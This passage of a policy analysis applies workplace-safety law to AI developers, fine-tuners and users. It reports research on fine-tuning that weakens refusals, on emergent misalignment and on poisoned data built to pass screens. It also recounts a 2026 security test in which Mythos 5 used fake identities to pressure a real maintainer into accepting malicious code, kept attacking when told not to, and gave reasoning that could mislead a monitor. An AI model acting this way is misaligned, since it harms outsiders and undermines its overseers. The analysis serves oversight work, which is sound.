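### What the experiments measured

An early experiment by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), showed that a company could weaken a model's refusals while trying only to make it more useful. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary examples of following instructions, and put 330 harmful requests to each model before and after. With one widely used dataset, the share of requests that drew a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama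 2, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a course. The researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as the code itself.

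Later results are less clear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports 12 fine-tuning runs that compare insecure code with an "educational" version. The model gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers rose to between 1.8% and 5.3% after training on insecure code, and to between 4.5% and 8% after training on the educational version, so the educational framing gave no protection in these runs. However, the margins of error are wide, and for four of the six insecure-code runs they include zero.

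*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied. Narrow fine-tuning did make the models misaligned, and at first a few good examples seemed to reverse this almost immediately. Much of that reversal turned out to depend on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

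Together, these studies give good evidence that fine-tuning can reduce a model's safety, but they don't provide a reliable way to predict by how much. A company that wants to know how its own fine-tuning affected safety has to test the fine-tuned model.

### Removing safeguards on purpose

A fine-tuner that deliberately removes a model's safeguards has created the hazard. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites studies in which researchers cheaply undid a model's safety training and kept most of its abilities. It also cites a study in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, and got past both the inspection of their data and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

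The steps a developer could have taken depend on how it released the model. A developer that hosts the model can screen customers' training data, test each modified version before the customer uses it, and revoke access. The GPT-4 study shows that such checks can fail. Even so, a developer that could have checked but never did would be in much the same position as Fama, the Georgia roofing company that could stop unsafe work but never inspected its sites.

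A developer cannot make these checks after it publishes a model's weights, but before publication its staff can try to remove the safeguards and measure what the model will then do. Researchers have known since 2023 that removing safeguards is cheap, so the developer can hardly call their removal unforeseeable. When deciding whether to publish, it should assume that someone will remove them.

### Weakening safeguards without knowing it

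Suppose a software company fine-tunes a model on a hospital's old letters, and the new version is more likely to give patients dangerous advice. The company did not intend this, but after Qi's results it had reason to check. It could have tested the model on the same risky requests before and after fine-tuning, which takes little time or money.

The test has to be large enough to catch infrequent failures. If a modified model gives a bad answer 4% of the time, a 20-question test has a 44% chance of missing the problem. With 100 questions, the chance falls to about 2%.

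The developer knows which safeguards it trained into the model and how it tested them, but the software company may not. The developer could supply a standard test, warn customers about kinds of training that have weakened the model before, and run the test itself if it hosts the modified version. The software company knows what the hospital will use the model for, and can add test questions about medicines and allergies that the developer would not think of.

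Developers and fine-tuners can't rely on checking the training data instead of the finished model, because data that passes a screen can still produce an unsafe model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude try to produce training data that would pass a screening program and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The experiment favoured the attacker, because Claude could practise against the screening program, which resembled one of several defences that Anthropic uses.

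A month later, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), by Clarke and colleagues, showed that testing a dataset separately can also mislead. Some of their poisoned data had no visible effect when they trained a model on it alone, but took effect once they mixed in clean data of the same kind. In their first demonstration, the hidden behaviour was a harmless one, answering one particular user in German. A company that tests a purchased dataset, finds no problem and combines it with its own records could still end up with a hidden fault.

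Researchers in both studies were trying to cause faults, so neither study shows how often a careful company would encounter them. It would be harsh to blame a small firm for missing a skilfully planted fault. The ordinary loss of refusals is easier to find, and a firm that sells a modified model without checking for it has not taken reasonable care.

A company may also be able to repair a fault it finds. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working as researchers had developed a method of further training that reduced ten common failures, including deception and flattery, without reducing the model's abilities. The method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. A fine-tuner with enough access could try something similar, or ask the developer to.

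### Exposing a defect that was already there

Fine-tuning may also bring out a fault that the developer left in the model. As its title indicates, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* holds that the new training activates a pattern already inside the model. The fine-tuner would then resemble a plasterer who removes a panel and exposes dangerous wiring that an electrician installed.

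The fine-tuner could not easily have found such a fault beforehand, since the model in that study gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the fine-tuner could find it with the same test that reveals an accidental loss of refusals. The developer had a better opportunity, because before release it could fine-tune its own model on several typical datasets and check the results. It could also look for warning signs inside the model, although *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that stable internal signs of emergent misalignment exist.

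Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning does not show whether the new data created a fault or exposed one already in the original model. If several unrelated fine-tuners see the same fault, the original model becomes the more likely source, but someone has to collect their reports, and the developer is the obvious company to do it.

An inspector could ask whether the developer tried foreseeable kinds of fine-tuning before release and whether the fine-tuner tested the version it supplied, without having to determine which company caused the fault.

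### Three ways to regulate modified models

Williams and colleagues give lawmakers three options: place duties on the companies that modify models, require the original developers to deal with the risks of modification, or pass no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law (the law of compensation for harm). They wrote before most of the experiments above, but their arguments hold up well.

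Regulating fine-tuners lets an inspectorate act directly against the company that made the dangerous change. The main objection is the number of companies involved. Williams and colleagues report that the Hugging Face website alone hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. An inspectorate could not examine them all, and heavy paperwork would hurt small firms most. Some fine-tuners also lack the access or information to find and repair a fault.

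These objections are strong when applied to requiring every fine-tuner to write a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough), but much weaker when applied to requiring a firm to run a standard test before it supplies a modified model to others. The objection about access applies mainly to hosted models, because a company that has downloaded the weights can examine them as closely as it likes.

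Regulating developers puts the work on a few large firms that already do some of it. The law could require them to test likely modifications, vet customers, monitor fine-tuning, forbid certain changes and leave a margin of safety for other changes. But no developer can foresee every modification, and most of these measures are impractical once the weights are public. A developer that fears punishment for its customers' mistakes may ban harmless changes or store large amounts of customers' private data. The inspectorate would also have no power over a reckless fine-tuner. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this gap by setting up a subsidiary to do the training the law forbids the parent to do.

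Guidance and tort law avoid most of these costs. Lawmakers can issue guidance quickly and revise it before making any of it compulsory, and tort law applies only where harm has happened. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", which is a fair reason for caution about compulsory rules, although they add that it is hard to prove a modification caused a particular harm. The same difficulty weakens tort law. An injured person would have to show which company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury, with little access to either company's records. Voluntary guidance is also limited, because thousands of small fine-tuners may never read it.

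Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance, require developers to account for likely modifications, and regulate some fine-tuners only if harm continues. The test they sketch would cover a fine-tuner only if the law already regulated the original model and the fine-tuner either had significantly altered the model's safeguards "intentionally or knowingly" or had other reasons to believe that the modification could create unacceptable risks. These reasons might include a warning from the developer, a large gain in dangerous abilities, or the use of a lot of computing power, which is the only one the EU's one-third test measures. A fine-tuner that met these conditions would register with the authorities and show that it either had not raised the risk too far or had dealt with the increase.

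This test works well for a company that strips out safeguards on purpose. It would probably not cover the software company that weakened a model by accident, since that company neither knew of the damage nor had a specific reason to suspect it. Worse, a company that ran no checks might escape duties that a more careful competitor would take on by finding a problem. OSHA's reasonable diligence standard also counts what a company could have found out, so it would give a fine-tuner a reason to check whether its changes had weakened the safeguards.

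### A weak rule that lowers safety

A rule for one company can change the others' incentives. Several economic models of this effect treat the supply chain as a game in which each company makes the most profitable choice, given what it expects the others to do.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine a game between a developer and a fine-tuner. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, and they agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then brings the model to a safety level s₀, and the fine-tuner raises it to a final level s₁. Either may withdraw if it would lose money, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, their profits are:

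developer's profit = δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

fine-tuner's profit = (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the developer and fine-tuner split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds safety until the next small improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Each stops at 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5. If the regulator requires the fine-tuner's product to reach 0.49, just below what the market already provides, the developer stops investing in safety because it knows the fine-tuner will have to reach 0.49 anyway.

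| | No regulation | Minimum of 0.49 for the fine-tuner only | Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by the fine-tuner | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuner's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

The fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, but a lower minimum can reduce safety further. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the developer stop investing, and final safety drops to the minimum. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak minimum reduces safety. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety.

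The last column of the table shows why companies might welcome regulation. With minimum levels for both firms, the product is twice as safe and both earn more. They could not reach this result by a promise alone, because without regulation the fine-tuner's promise would not be believable. If the developer invested 0.5 first, the fine-tuner would earn more by stopping at a final level of 0.75 than by going on to 1. The developer's profit would then be 0.125, less than it earned without any deal.

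Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which the companies chose both safety and performance, and found the same two effects. In a separate example with one developer and three fine-tuners, setting a minimum safety level for only the fine-tuners made products less safe in two of the three markets.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the companies know each other's costs, nobody cheats, a single number can describe safety, and customers pay more for a safer product. The last is doubtful for a hospital's letter program because the hospital may not be able to tell which product is safer. The results are best read as a warning that a duty placed only on the fine-tuner can give the developer an excuse to do less.

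### Models in which competition matters

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more reassuring conclusion about weak rules. The paper models a game in which one developer serves several competing firms. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms then decide how much safety training to add, and finally how much to produce. In the basic version, only the firms face fines or lose reputation after an accident.

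Each firm has a target level of safety, beyond which further training would cost more than the accidents it would prevent, and the firm provides whatever the developer has not. If a firm's target is 100 units and the developer's work is worth 40 to it, the firm adds 60. If the developer's contribution falls to 30, the firm adds 70. A legal minimum of 90 for total safety would change nothing because the firm already reaches 100, but a minimum of 120 would raise safety. Setting a minimum for the developer does not reduce the total.

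Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their simplified costs and their omission of competition and detailed bargaining. The two games also differ in how the fine-tuner behaves without regulation. In the simple version of the earlier game, it adds a fixed amount of safety and does not make up for a developer that does too little until the law forces it to. In Tsoy's game, it already does so voluntarily. Whether a weak rule backfires therefore depends on whether accidents are expensive enough for fine-tuners to make up the shortfall without regulation.

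Tsoy also finds that the developer may invest too little, because its safety training benefits every firm but its fees recover only part of that benefit. The firms would collectively gain by paying for more safety training, but they don't do so when each bargains separately. This supports some regulation of developers, though very strict rules could drive the developer out of the market or discourage firms from using its model. Tsoy assumes similar firms, perfect enforcement and an AI product that does not transform its market. The analysis also excludes catastrophic risks, so it has little bearing on whether a developer should publish a model that could help someone build a weapon.

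Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study what benefits consumers rather than what makes a product safe. In their economic model, one developer sets prices for fine-tuning and for running the finished AI model. Two competing firms then choose how much data to train on before setting their own prices. More data raises quality, and customers respond to both quality and price.

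Policies that strengthen competition on quality, such as penalties for exaggerating what an AI product can do, always benefit consumers in this model. Stronger price competition benefits them only when computing and data preparation are expensive enough. When these are cheap, lower prices reduce the reward for quality so much that firms do less fine-tuning, which leaves consumers worse off. Subsidies for computing power are worth their cost only when computing and data preparation are cheap. If customers could see how safe a product was, they might treat safety as part of its quality, and publishing test results would then encourage firms to make their products safer. Qian and colleagues do not test this possibility.

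None of these three models includes a developer's choice to publish its weights. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyzes that choice as a game in which a developer decides how open to make its model and gains legal exemptions once its openness passes a threshold set by the regulator. Developers face a similar decision under the EU's exemptions for open-source models.

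The models of Laufer, Tsoy and Qian also assume that a fine-tuner can only add to the safety or quality of what it receives. In Qi's experiments, however, fine-tuning on ordinary data made two language models markedly less safe. A minimum standard for the developer's original model would not catch that loss, so someone has to test the model again after the last company has changed it.

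## A talking toy and a government security test

When the companies in a supply chain do not test a finished AI product well enough, an outsider may be the first to find its faults. This happened in November 2025 with Kumma, a talking teddy bear for children that ran on an OpenAI model. OpenAI could cut off the toy's maker but did not design or sell the toy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was in almost the opposite position in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project during a security test. AISI controlled nearly everything about the test except how Anthropic had trained the model.

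### What Kumma told its testers

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, has published reports on dangerous toys for 40 years. For its latest, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), PIRG tested four toys with built-in chatbots. The toys were marketed for children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI teddy bear crosses the line*. Combs (2025) reports that the toy also explained how to light a match and sometimes discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations of more than ten minutes. The testers had brought up sex first, but according to the passage quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season*, the toy then introduced new sexual topics and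 became more graphic.

PIRG found the faults fairly easily, but it was looking for them in a handful of toys, so its results don't show how often a child would hear such things. A toymaker should expect long conversations, because a child may talk to a favourite toy for an hour. Testing the toy with a few single questions before it went on sale might have missed the worst of what PIRG found.

FoloToy, a Singapore company, made Kumma and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Moneywise. FoloToy was better placed than OpenAI to prevent the answers about knives. Telling an adult where people usually keep knives is harmless, so a general-purpose model has little reason to refuse. But FoloToy knew the person asking would probably be a small child, and could have instructed the model accordingly or filtered its answers. The sexual conversations are harder to blame on FoloToy alone, because OpenAI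 also trains its models to avoid some sexual content and can check what passes through its service.

### OpenAI's rules and the suspension

OpenAI's usage policies prohibited anyone from using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise people under 18. A company that aimed a product at children also had to get parents' consent and obey child protection laws, including the US law on children's online privacy where it applied, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. These rules made FoloToy responsible for the result, but getting parents' consent does not prevent a toy bear from explaining how to light a match.

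Either OpenAI checked the finished toy before supplying the model and missed faults that a consumer group then found, or it did not check and relied on the model's training and on FoloToy to follow the rules. Both would be weak supervision of a product for three-year-olds.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its report. "We suspended this developer for violating our policies," OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025). FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys, according to an email from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund to its supporters. Combs reports that FoloToy then did an internal safety audit and changed the toy. By December, Kumma was on sale again.

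The speed of the suspension shows an advantage of hosted models. The maker of an ordinary dangerous toy has to find the buyers and persuade them to send it back. OpenAI could cut off bears that children already had, as long as the bears relied on FoloToy's access to OpenAI's service. But OpenAI used this power only after PIRG publicized what the bear was saying.

How FoloToy regained access, or whether it needed to, is less clear. According to Ars Technica, the terms of the suspension were not disclosed. Kumma's return to the shops doesn't prove that OpenAI had restored access, because a toymaker can switch to another company's model. Others can also learn less from the suspension without knowing its terms. OSHA expects a controlling employer to have graduated penalties, and a developer could likewise restore access in stages as a toy passes specified tests. If the developer published those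 tests, other toymakers could run them before selling their toys.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done to prevent the harm | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | How GPT-4o generally behaved; what passed through its service, as far as it looked | Ask for tests before supplying the model, check the traffic, or cut off access | Suspended FoloToy a day after the report |
| FoloToy | That children would use the toy; how it had set up the model | Instruct the model differently, add filters, test long conversations, or delay the sale | Stopped sales, audited and changed the toy, then sold it again |
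| PIRG | What the toy said in its tests | Nothing directly | Published its findings |
| Parents | How FoloToy marketed the toy; anything they overheard | Not buy it, or supervise its use | Had to rely on the companies unless they listened in |

### Knowing who the customers are

A developer can supervise a toymaker only if it knows that the toymaker is using its model. In December 2025, journalists asked OpenAI about a second toy company, Alilo. A representative told Ars Technica that OpenAI was investigating Alilo and whether the company was sending traffic through its service. OpenAI's uncertainty is understandable, because a toymaker can buy access through another firm or falsely claim to use a famous model. But it clearly illustrates the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues described, since the developer may not know that children are talking to its model.

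A developer may also have too many customers to send an inspector to each one. PIRG's report counts more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone, according to Straight Arrow News. The developer could instead ask every new business customer whether its product is for children, and require test results from those that say yes. A toymaker might lie, but the developer could buy a sample of the toys and talk to them, as PIRG did.

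Closer monitoring of traffic would catch more problems, but the developer might have to store and read children's conversations. A test before sale is better for privacy because adults can play the child. The toymaker would need to repeat the test after each significant change to the model.

### A security test on the open internet

AISI's customer relationship with Anthropic was very different. AISI is an expert in dangerous uses of AI, and in July 2026 it was testing how capable the models were at attacking computer networks. It ran a challenge 122 times across seven models, each of which had to retrieve a protected piece of data in simulated networks. In ten runs, a model took actions on the real internet against people and organisations unconnected with the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions came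 from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. It used several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. A member of the public had been suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

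#### Who removed the safeguards

AISI ran the test without two of the usual protections. One was the classifiers that developers normally put around their most capable models to block dangerous requests about hacking. AISI says it switched these off, as a trusted testing partner may do, to measure the models' full abilities. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* instead describes Mythos 5 as a restricted model that comes without the classifiers Anthropic puts around Fable 5. On either account, Anthropic let AISI use the model without classifiers, and AISI chose to do so.

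AISI also gave the models internet access so that they could download tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that this was deliberate. The models did not break out of a sealed environment. AISI had not told them to avoid using the internet against real people, because it had not thought this necessary. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, less capable models, and admits that it was too slow to reconsider.

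The instructions for some of the challenges also mistakenly prohibited the use of a network that the model needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to use it anyway in seven of the ten runs with these instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Correct instructions might have prevented some of the trouble, but AISI found that models also acted against outsiders in runs where the intended solution was possible.

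#### Who could have stopped it

AISI could have stopped any run at any time, but nobody was watching the runs for this kind of behaviour. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not flag unusual data leaving a test system until the morning of 28 July. Staff found the malicious code change, ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The most serious run had already ended, but only because the model used up its allowance of text, according to XenoSpectrum.

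Like the roofing company Fama, AISI could have stopped dangerous work but was not looking for it. AISI has a better defence than Fama because it had some monitoring, acted on the first alarm and publicly reported its own failings. But it knew more than Fama about how unusual the danger was, and an organisation that removes a model's safeguards to see what it can do has a strong reason to watch the model while it runs.

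Anthropic's power came mostly from deciding whether to supply the model. It could have required AISI to limit internet access or monitor each run live as a condition of running Mythos 5 without classifiers. It is less clear that Anthropic could have intervened once the runs started, because AISI's own staff discovered the problem.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done to prevent the harm | What it did |
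|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How it had trained and tested Mythos 5; that evaluators ran it without cyber safeguards | Train the model differently, or attach conditions to its use without safeguards | Supplied the model, then investigated and published its analysis |
| AISI | The test's design, the missing classifiers and the open internet access; what the models were doing, if it had looked | Restrict access, monitor live, correct the instructions, or stop the runs | Stopped all runs within an hour of the alarm, contacted affected parties and published a report |
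| GitHub | Activity on its own site | Block accounts that broke its terms | Helped AISI to remove what the models had left and to notify users |
| The maintainer | The proposed code and the messages urging its approval | Refuse the code | Refused it |

The maintainer had the least information and no say in the test, yet was the last barrier between the malicious code and the project's users. AISI could have protected all these people without improving the model by keeping it away from the public, just as TCP could have kept its crew away from the wellhead. AISI has since adopted that principle. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

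### Two accounts of the cause

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October 2026, after sharing transcripts and discussing their findings. Both treat the behaviour as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as its makers and users intended. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree.

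In August, AISI left open how far the model had mistaken the real people for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this with simulated replays, in which nothing the model did reached the real internet. Shortly before it submitted the malicious code, Mythos 5 had been given a summary of its own earlier work. They inserted into this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

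With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. A mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore cannot fully explain the behaviour.

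Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning" toward whatever conclusion allowed the task to continue. One of its arguments was that a responsible test would never direct an attack at a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 relied on AISI's presumed carefulness to justify going ahead, much as the Grenfell firms had relied on one another's competence.

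The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Anthropic's later models had much lower rates, at 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

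Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to this improvement, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly right. AISI's caution is justified, because customers need to know how a model will behave outside tests.

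AISI could not settle the question by itself. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's training rewarded completing tasks in a way that encouraged convenient reasoning, but they describe their evidence as indirect because they lacked information about the training. Anthropic has that information, and AISI had the records of its own test. The two organisations agreed terms that let a few researchers on each side read the complete transcripts, which AISI is also sharing with METR, an independent evaluator, for further review. They could have agreed those terms before the test, along with a rule about who would watch the runs.

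### Supervising an expert customer

A developer still needs to check even when its customer is an expert. In four other incidents, which Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models entered real computer systems during tests built by an outside evaluation partner. Anthropic meant the models to have no internet access, but a configuration error connected them. It found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth, from January, because the search left some transcripts out. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

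The searches show that a developer can supervise a partner's work on a very large scale if it holds the records. But the searches came too late to keep the models out of the systems. Checking before each test that the internet connection was really off would have taken far less work. In AISI's test, that check would have revealed nothing unexpected, because the connection was open on purpose. Anthropic would instead have had to ask what AISI was doing to keep the model away from the public.

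Automatic monitoring could catch problems sooner, but it may fail when it depends on the model's own explanation. In one of those four incidents, Anthropic's monitoring program, which reviews transcripts after a run, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The alarm at AISI did not have this weakness, because data leaving the network triggered it regardless of the reasons the model gave.

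## The worksite rules applied to one AI supply chain

The talking toy and the security test each involved mainly one developer and one customer. Many AI products involve more companies, so this section applies all the worksite rules to one invented example with four companies.

A developer trains a general-purpose language model. A health software firm sells a product that uses the model to draft treatment notes for doctors. A cloud company runs it on its servers, and a chain of 40 clinics buys it. The software firm first demonstrates the product with the developer's original model. When a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, is about to receive fluconazole, an antifungal drug, the draft warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding. The clinics' managers are impressed and cancel their old interaction checker, a separate program that showed such warnings in pop-ups.

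The firm then fine-tunes the model on the clinics' past notes. Doctors rarely typed these warnings into their notes because the pop-up already showed them, so the model learns to leave the warnings out. A doctor approves a draft with no warning, and the patient bleeds.

Each company had some reason to think patients were safe. The software firm believed the old checker was still running, while the clinics' managers believed the new product had replaced it. The developer had tested only its original model, and nobody at the cloud company read the notes.

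### Has anyone proposed this before?

Nobody seems to have published a mapping of OSHA's four roles onto AI companies, though several proposals are similar. The mapping below is an original analysis, not a description of current law.

The closest proposal comes from Carnegie UK (2022), a British foundation, which suggested to a parliamentary committee that the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 be the baseline for regulating AI, with the existing regulator in each industry in charge. Section 6 of the Act makes anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work responsible for its safety and for any necessary testing. Carnegie UK cited a 2018 parliamentary answer in which the government said that this section "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software", and complained that the Act's application to AI had "languished in obscurity". A ministerial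 answer does not bind a British court, but Australia has nothing as clear on whether software counts as plant. The proposal does not explain how to divide the duty when several companies have shaped the same model.

In the United States, Rabinowitz, in *Missed Opportunities*, argued for applying OSHA's multi-employer policy to franchises and supply chains but did not mention AI. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which covers robots and other AI with a physical body, recommends obligations in proportion to the decisions each company makes and the controls it exercises, along with records that connect a model's version to what happened in use. An Australian Senate committee recommended in November 2024 that the government apply workplace safety law to the risks of AI at work, according to Allens' *Applying WHS principles to the regulation of AI in the workplace* (2025).

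### The four US roles, assigned twice

To show which role each company would have, this section makes two false assumptions for now: that a safety standard requires prescribing software to show known serious interactions, and that OSHA's policy protects patients as if they were workers.

| Company | If the developer's model is hosted | If the developer published its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Controlling employer, if it can make the software firm fix the product; possibly a creating employer | Possibly a creating employer; no control after release |
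| Health software firm | Creating and correcting employer; controlling employer for its own product | The same, with full access to the weights |
| Cloud company | Usually no role; correcting employer if someone hires it to run a medical safety filter | The same |
| Clinic chain | Exposing employer | Exposing employer; also correcting and controlling employer if it runs the model itself |

The health software firm is the clearest creating employer, because its training removed the warning. It would be one even without authority over the clinics. Reed Smith's *Occupational Safety* describes a case in which an administrative judge cleared a crane company, ACrane Rental, after considering only whether it was a controlling employer. OSHRC sent the case back because the judge should also have considered whether the company had created the hazard.

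To meet its duty, the firm would have to test the model on a list of dangerous drug combinations before and after fine-tuning, and withhold any version that lost warnings. If it maintains the product, it is also a correcting employer and must repeat the test after each update. With open weights, it can keep one version unchanged, so a good test result stays valid for longer. A hosted model may change when the developer updates it, so the firm needs notice of updates.

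The developer of a hosted model is harder to classify. Rabinowitz reads *IBP v. Herman*, a 1998 D.C. Circuit decision, to mean that a company is not a controlling employer if its only power over a contractor is to end the contract. Being able to close a customer's account, as OpenAI did with the toymaker, might therefore not be enough to make a developer a controlling employer. But many developers can also screen training data, set conditions of use and test modified versions. A developer that has to approve each fine-tuned model before release would probably be a controlling employer. It would have to ask the software firm for its test results, look more closely at a firm it had never worked with, and impose penalties if the firm ignored a problem.

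If the developer published its weights, it has no such power over the firm. The developer might still be a creating employer if ordinary fine-tuning strips warnings from its model and it could have discovered this. Before release, it should fine-tune the model on a few typical datasets, including medical notes, and publish what happens to the warnings.

The cloud company can switch off its machines, but under *IBP* that power alone would not make it a controlling employer. If the software firm or the clinics hired it to run a filter that screens for missing warnings, it would resemble the carpentry firm that maintains the guardrails in OSHA's directive. It would then have to check regularly that the filter works.

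As the exposing employer, the clinic chain would have to use reasonable diligence to find the hazard. It could have run the old checker alongside the new product for a month and compared the two. Once it learned of the missing warnings, it would have to ask the software firm to fix them, tell its doctors, and protect patients in the meantime by restoring the old checker or having a pharmacist review each prescription. If it couldn't protect patients in the meantime, it should stop using the product. A clinic chain that runs an open-weights model itself would also have to repair or replace the model.

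### What British and Australian rules would add

OSHA would assign these roles after someone found a violation. Rules like those for British construction would instead require the clinic chain, as client, to appoint a principal designer before the fine-tuning began. The software firm would be the natural choice because it controls the design. It would have to coordinate the design work and make sure everyone who shaped the model had dealt with foreseeable risks. The clinics would have to tell the firm about the setting, including their plan to cancel the old checker. A principal contractor, perhaps the clinics' own technology department, would then manage the product's introduction.

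British law also requires a file that stays with the building. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) proposes a similar structure for AI, with separate safety arguments for the general-purpose model, for a model trained for a specific purpose, and for the wider system in which people use it. In the clinic example, the developer could supply the first argument from its own tests. The software firm would have had nothing to put in the second because it never tested the fine-tuned model, and a competent reader would notice the gap.

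This approach depends on the client making a sensible appointment. If the clinic chain appointed nobody, it would take on the duties itself, as the client at Grenfell did, and might understand them no better than that client. An appointment also could not bind a developer that had published its weights and never heard of the clinics. The software firm that chose the model would then have to make sure it was suitable, by analogy with the British rule on foreign designs.

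Australian law would also require the software firm and the clinic chain to consult each other, so far as was reasonably practicable, about what each was doing about drug interactions. They could have learned from one conversation that each was relying on the other. Each would also have to meet its own duty in full. A clause in the firm's terms that made the clinics responsible for every omission would be void so far as it purported to transfer the firm's duty. The developer of a hosted model could join these consultations if it had a duty under the Act, which is uncertain, but a developer that published its model's weights would not know whom to consult.

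### A site, an inspector and a way to stop

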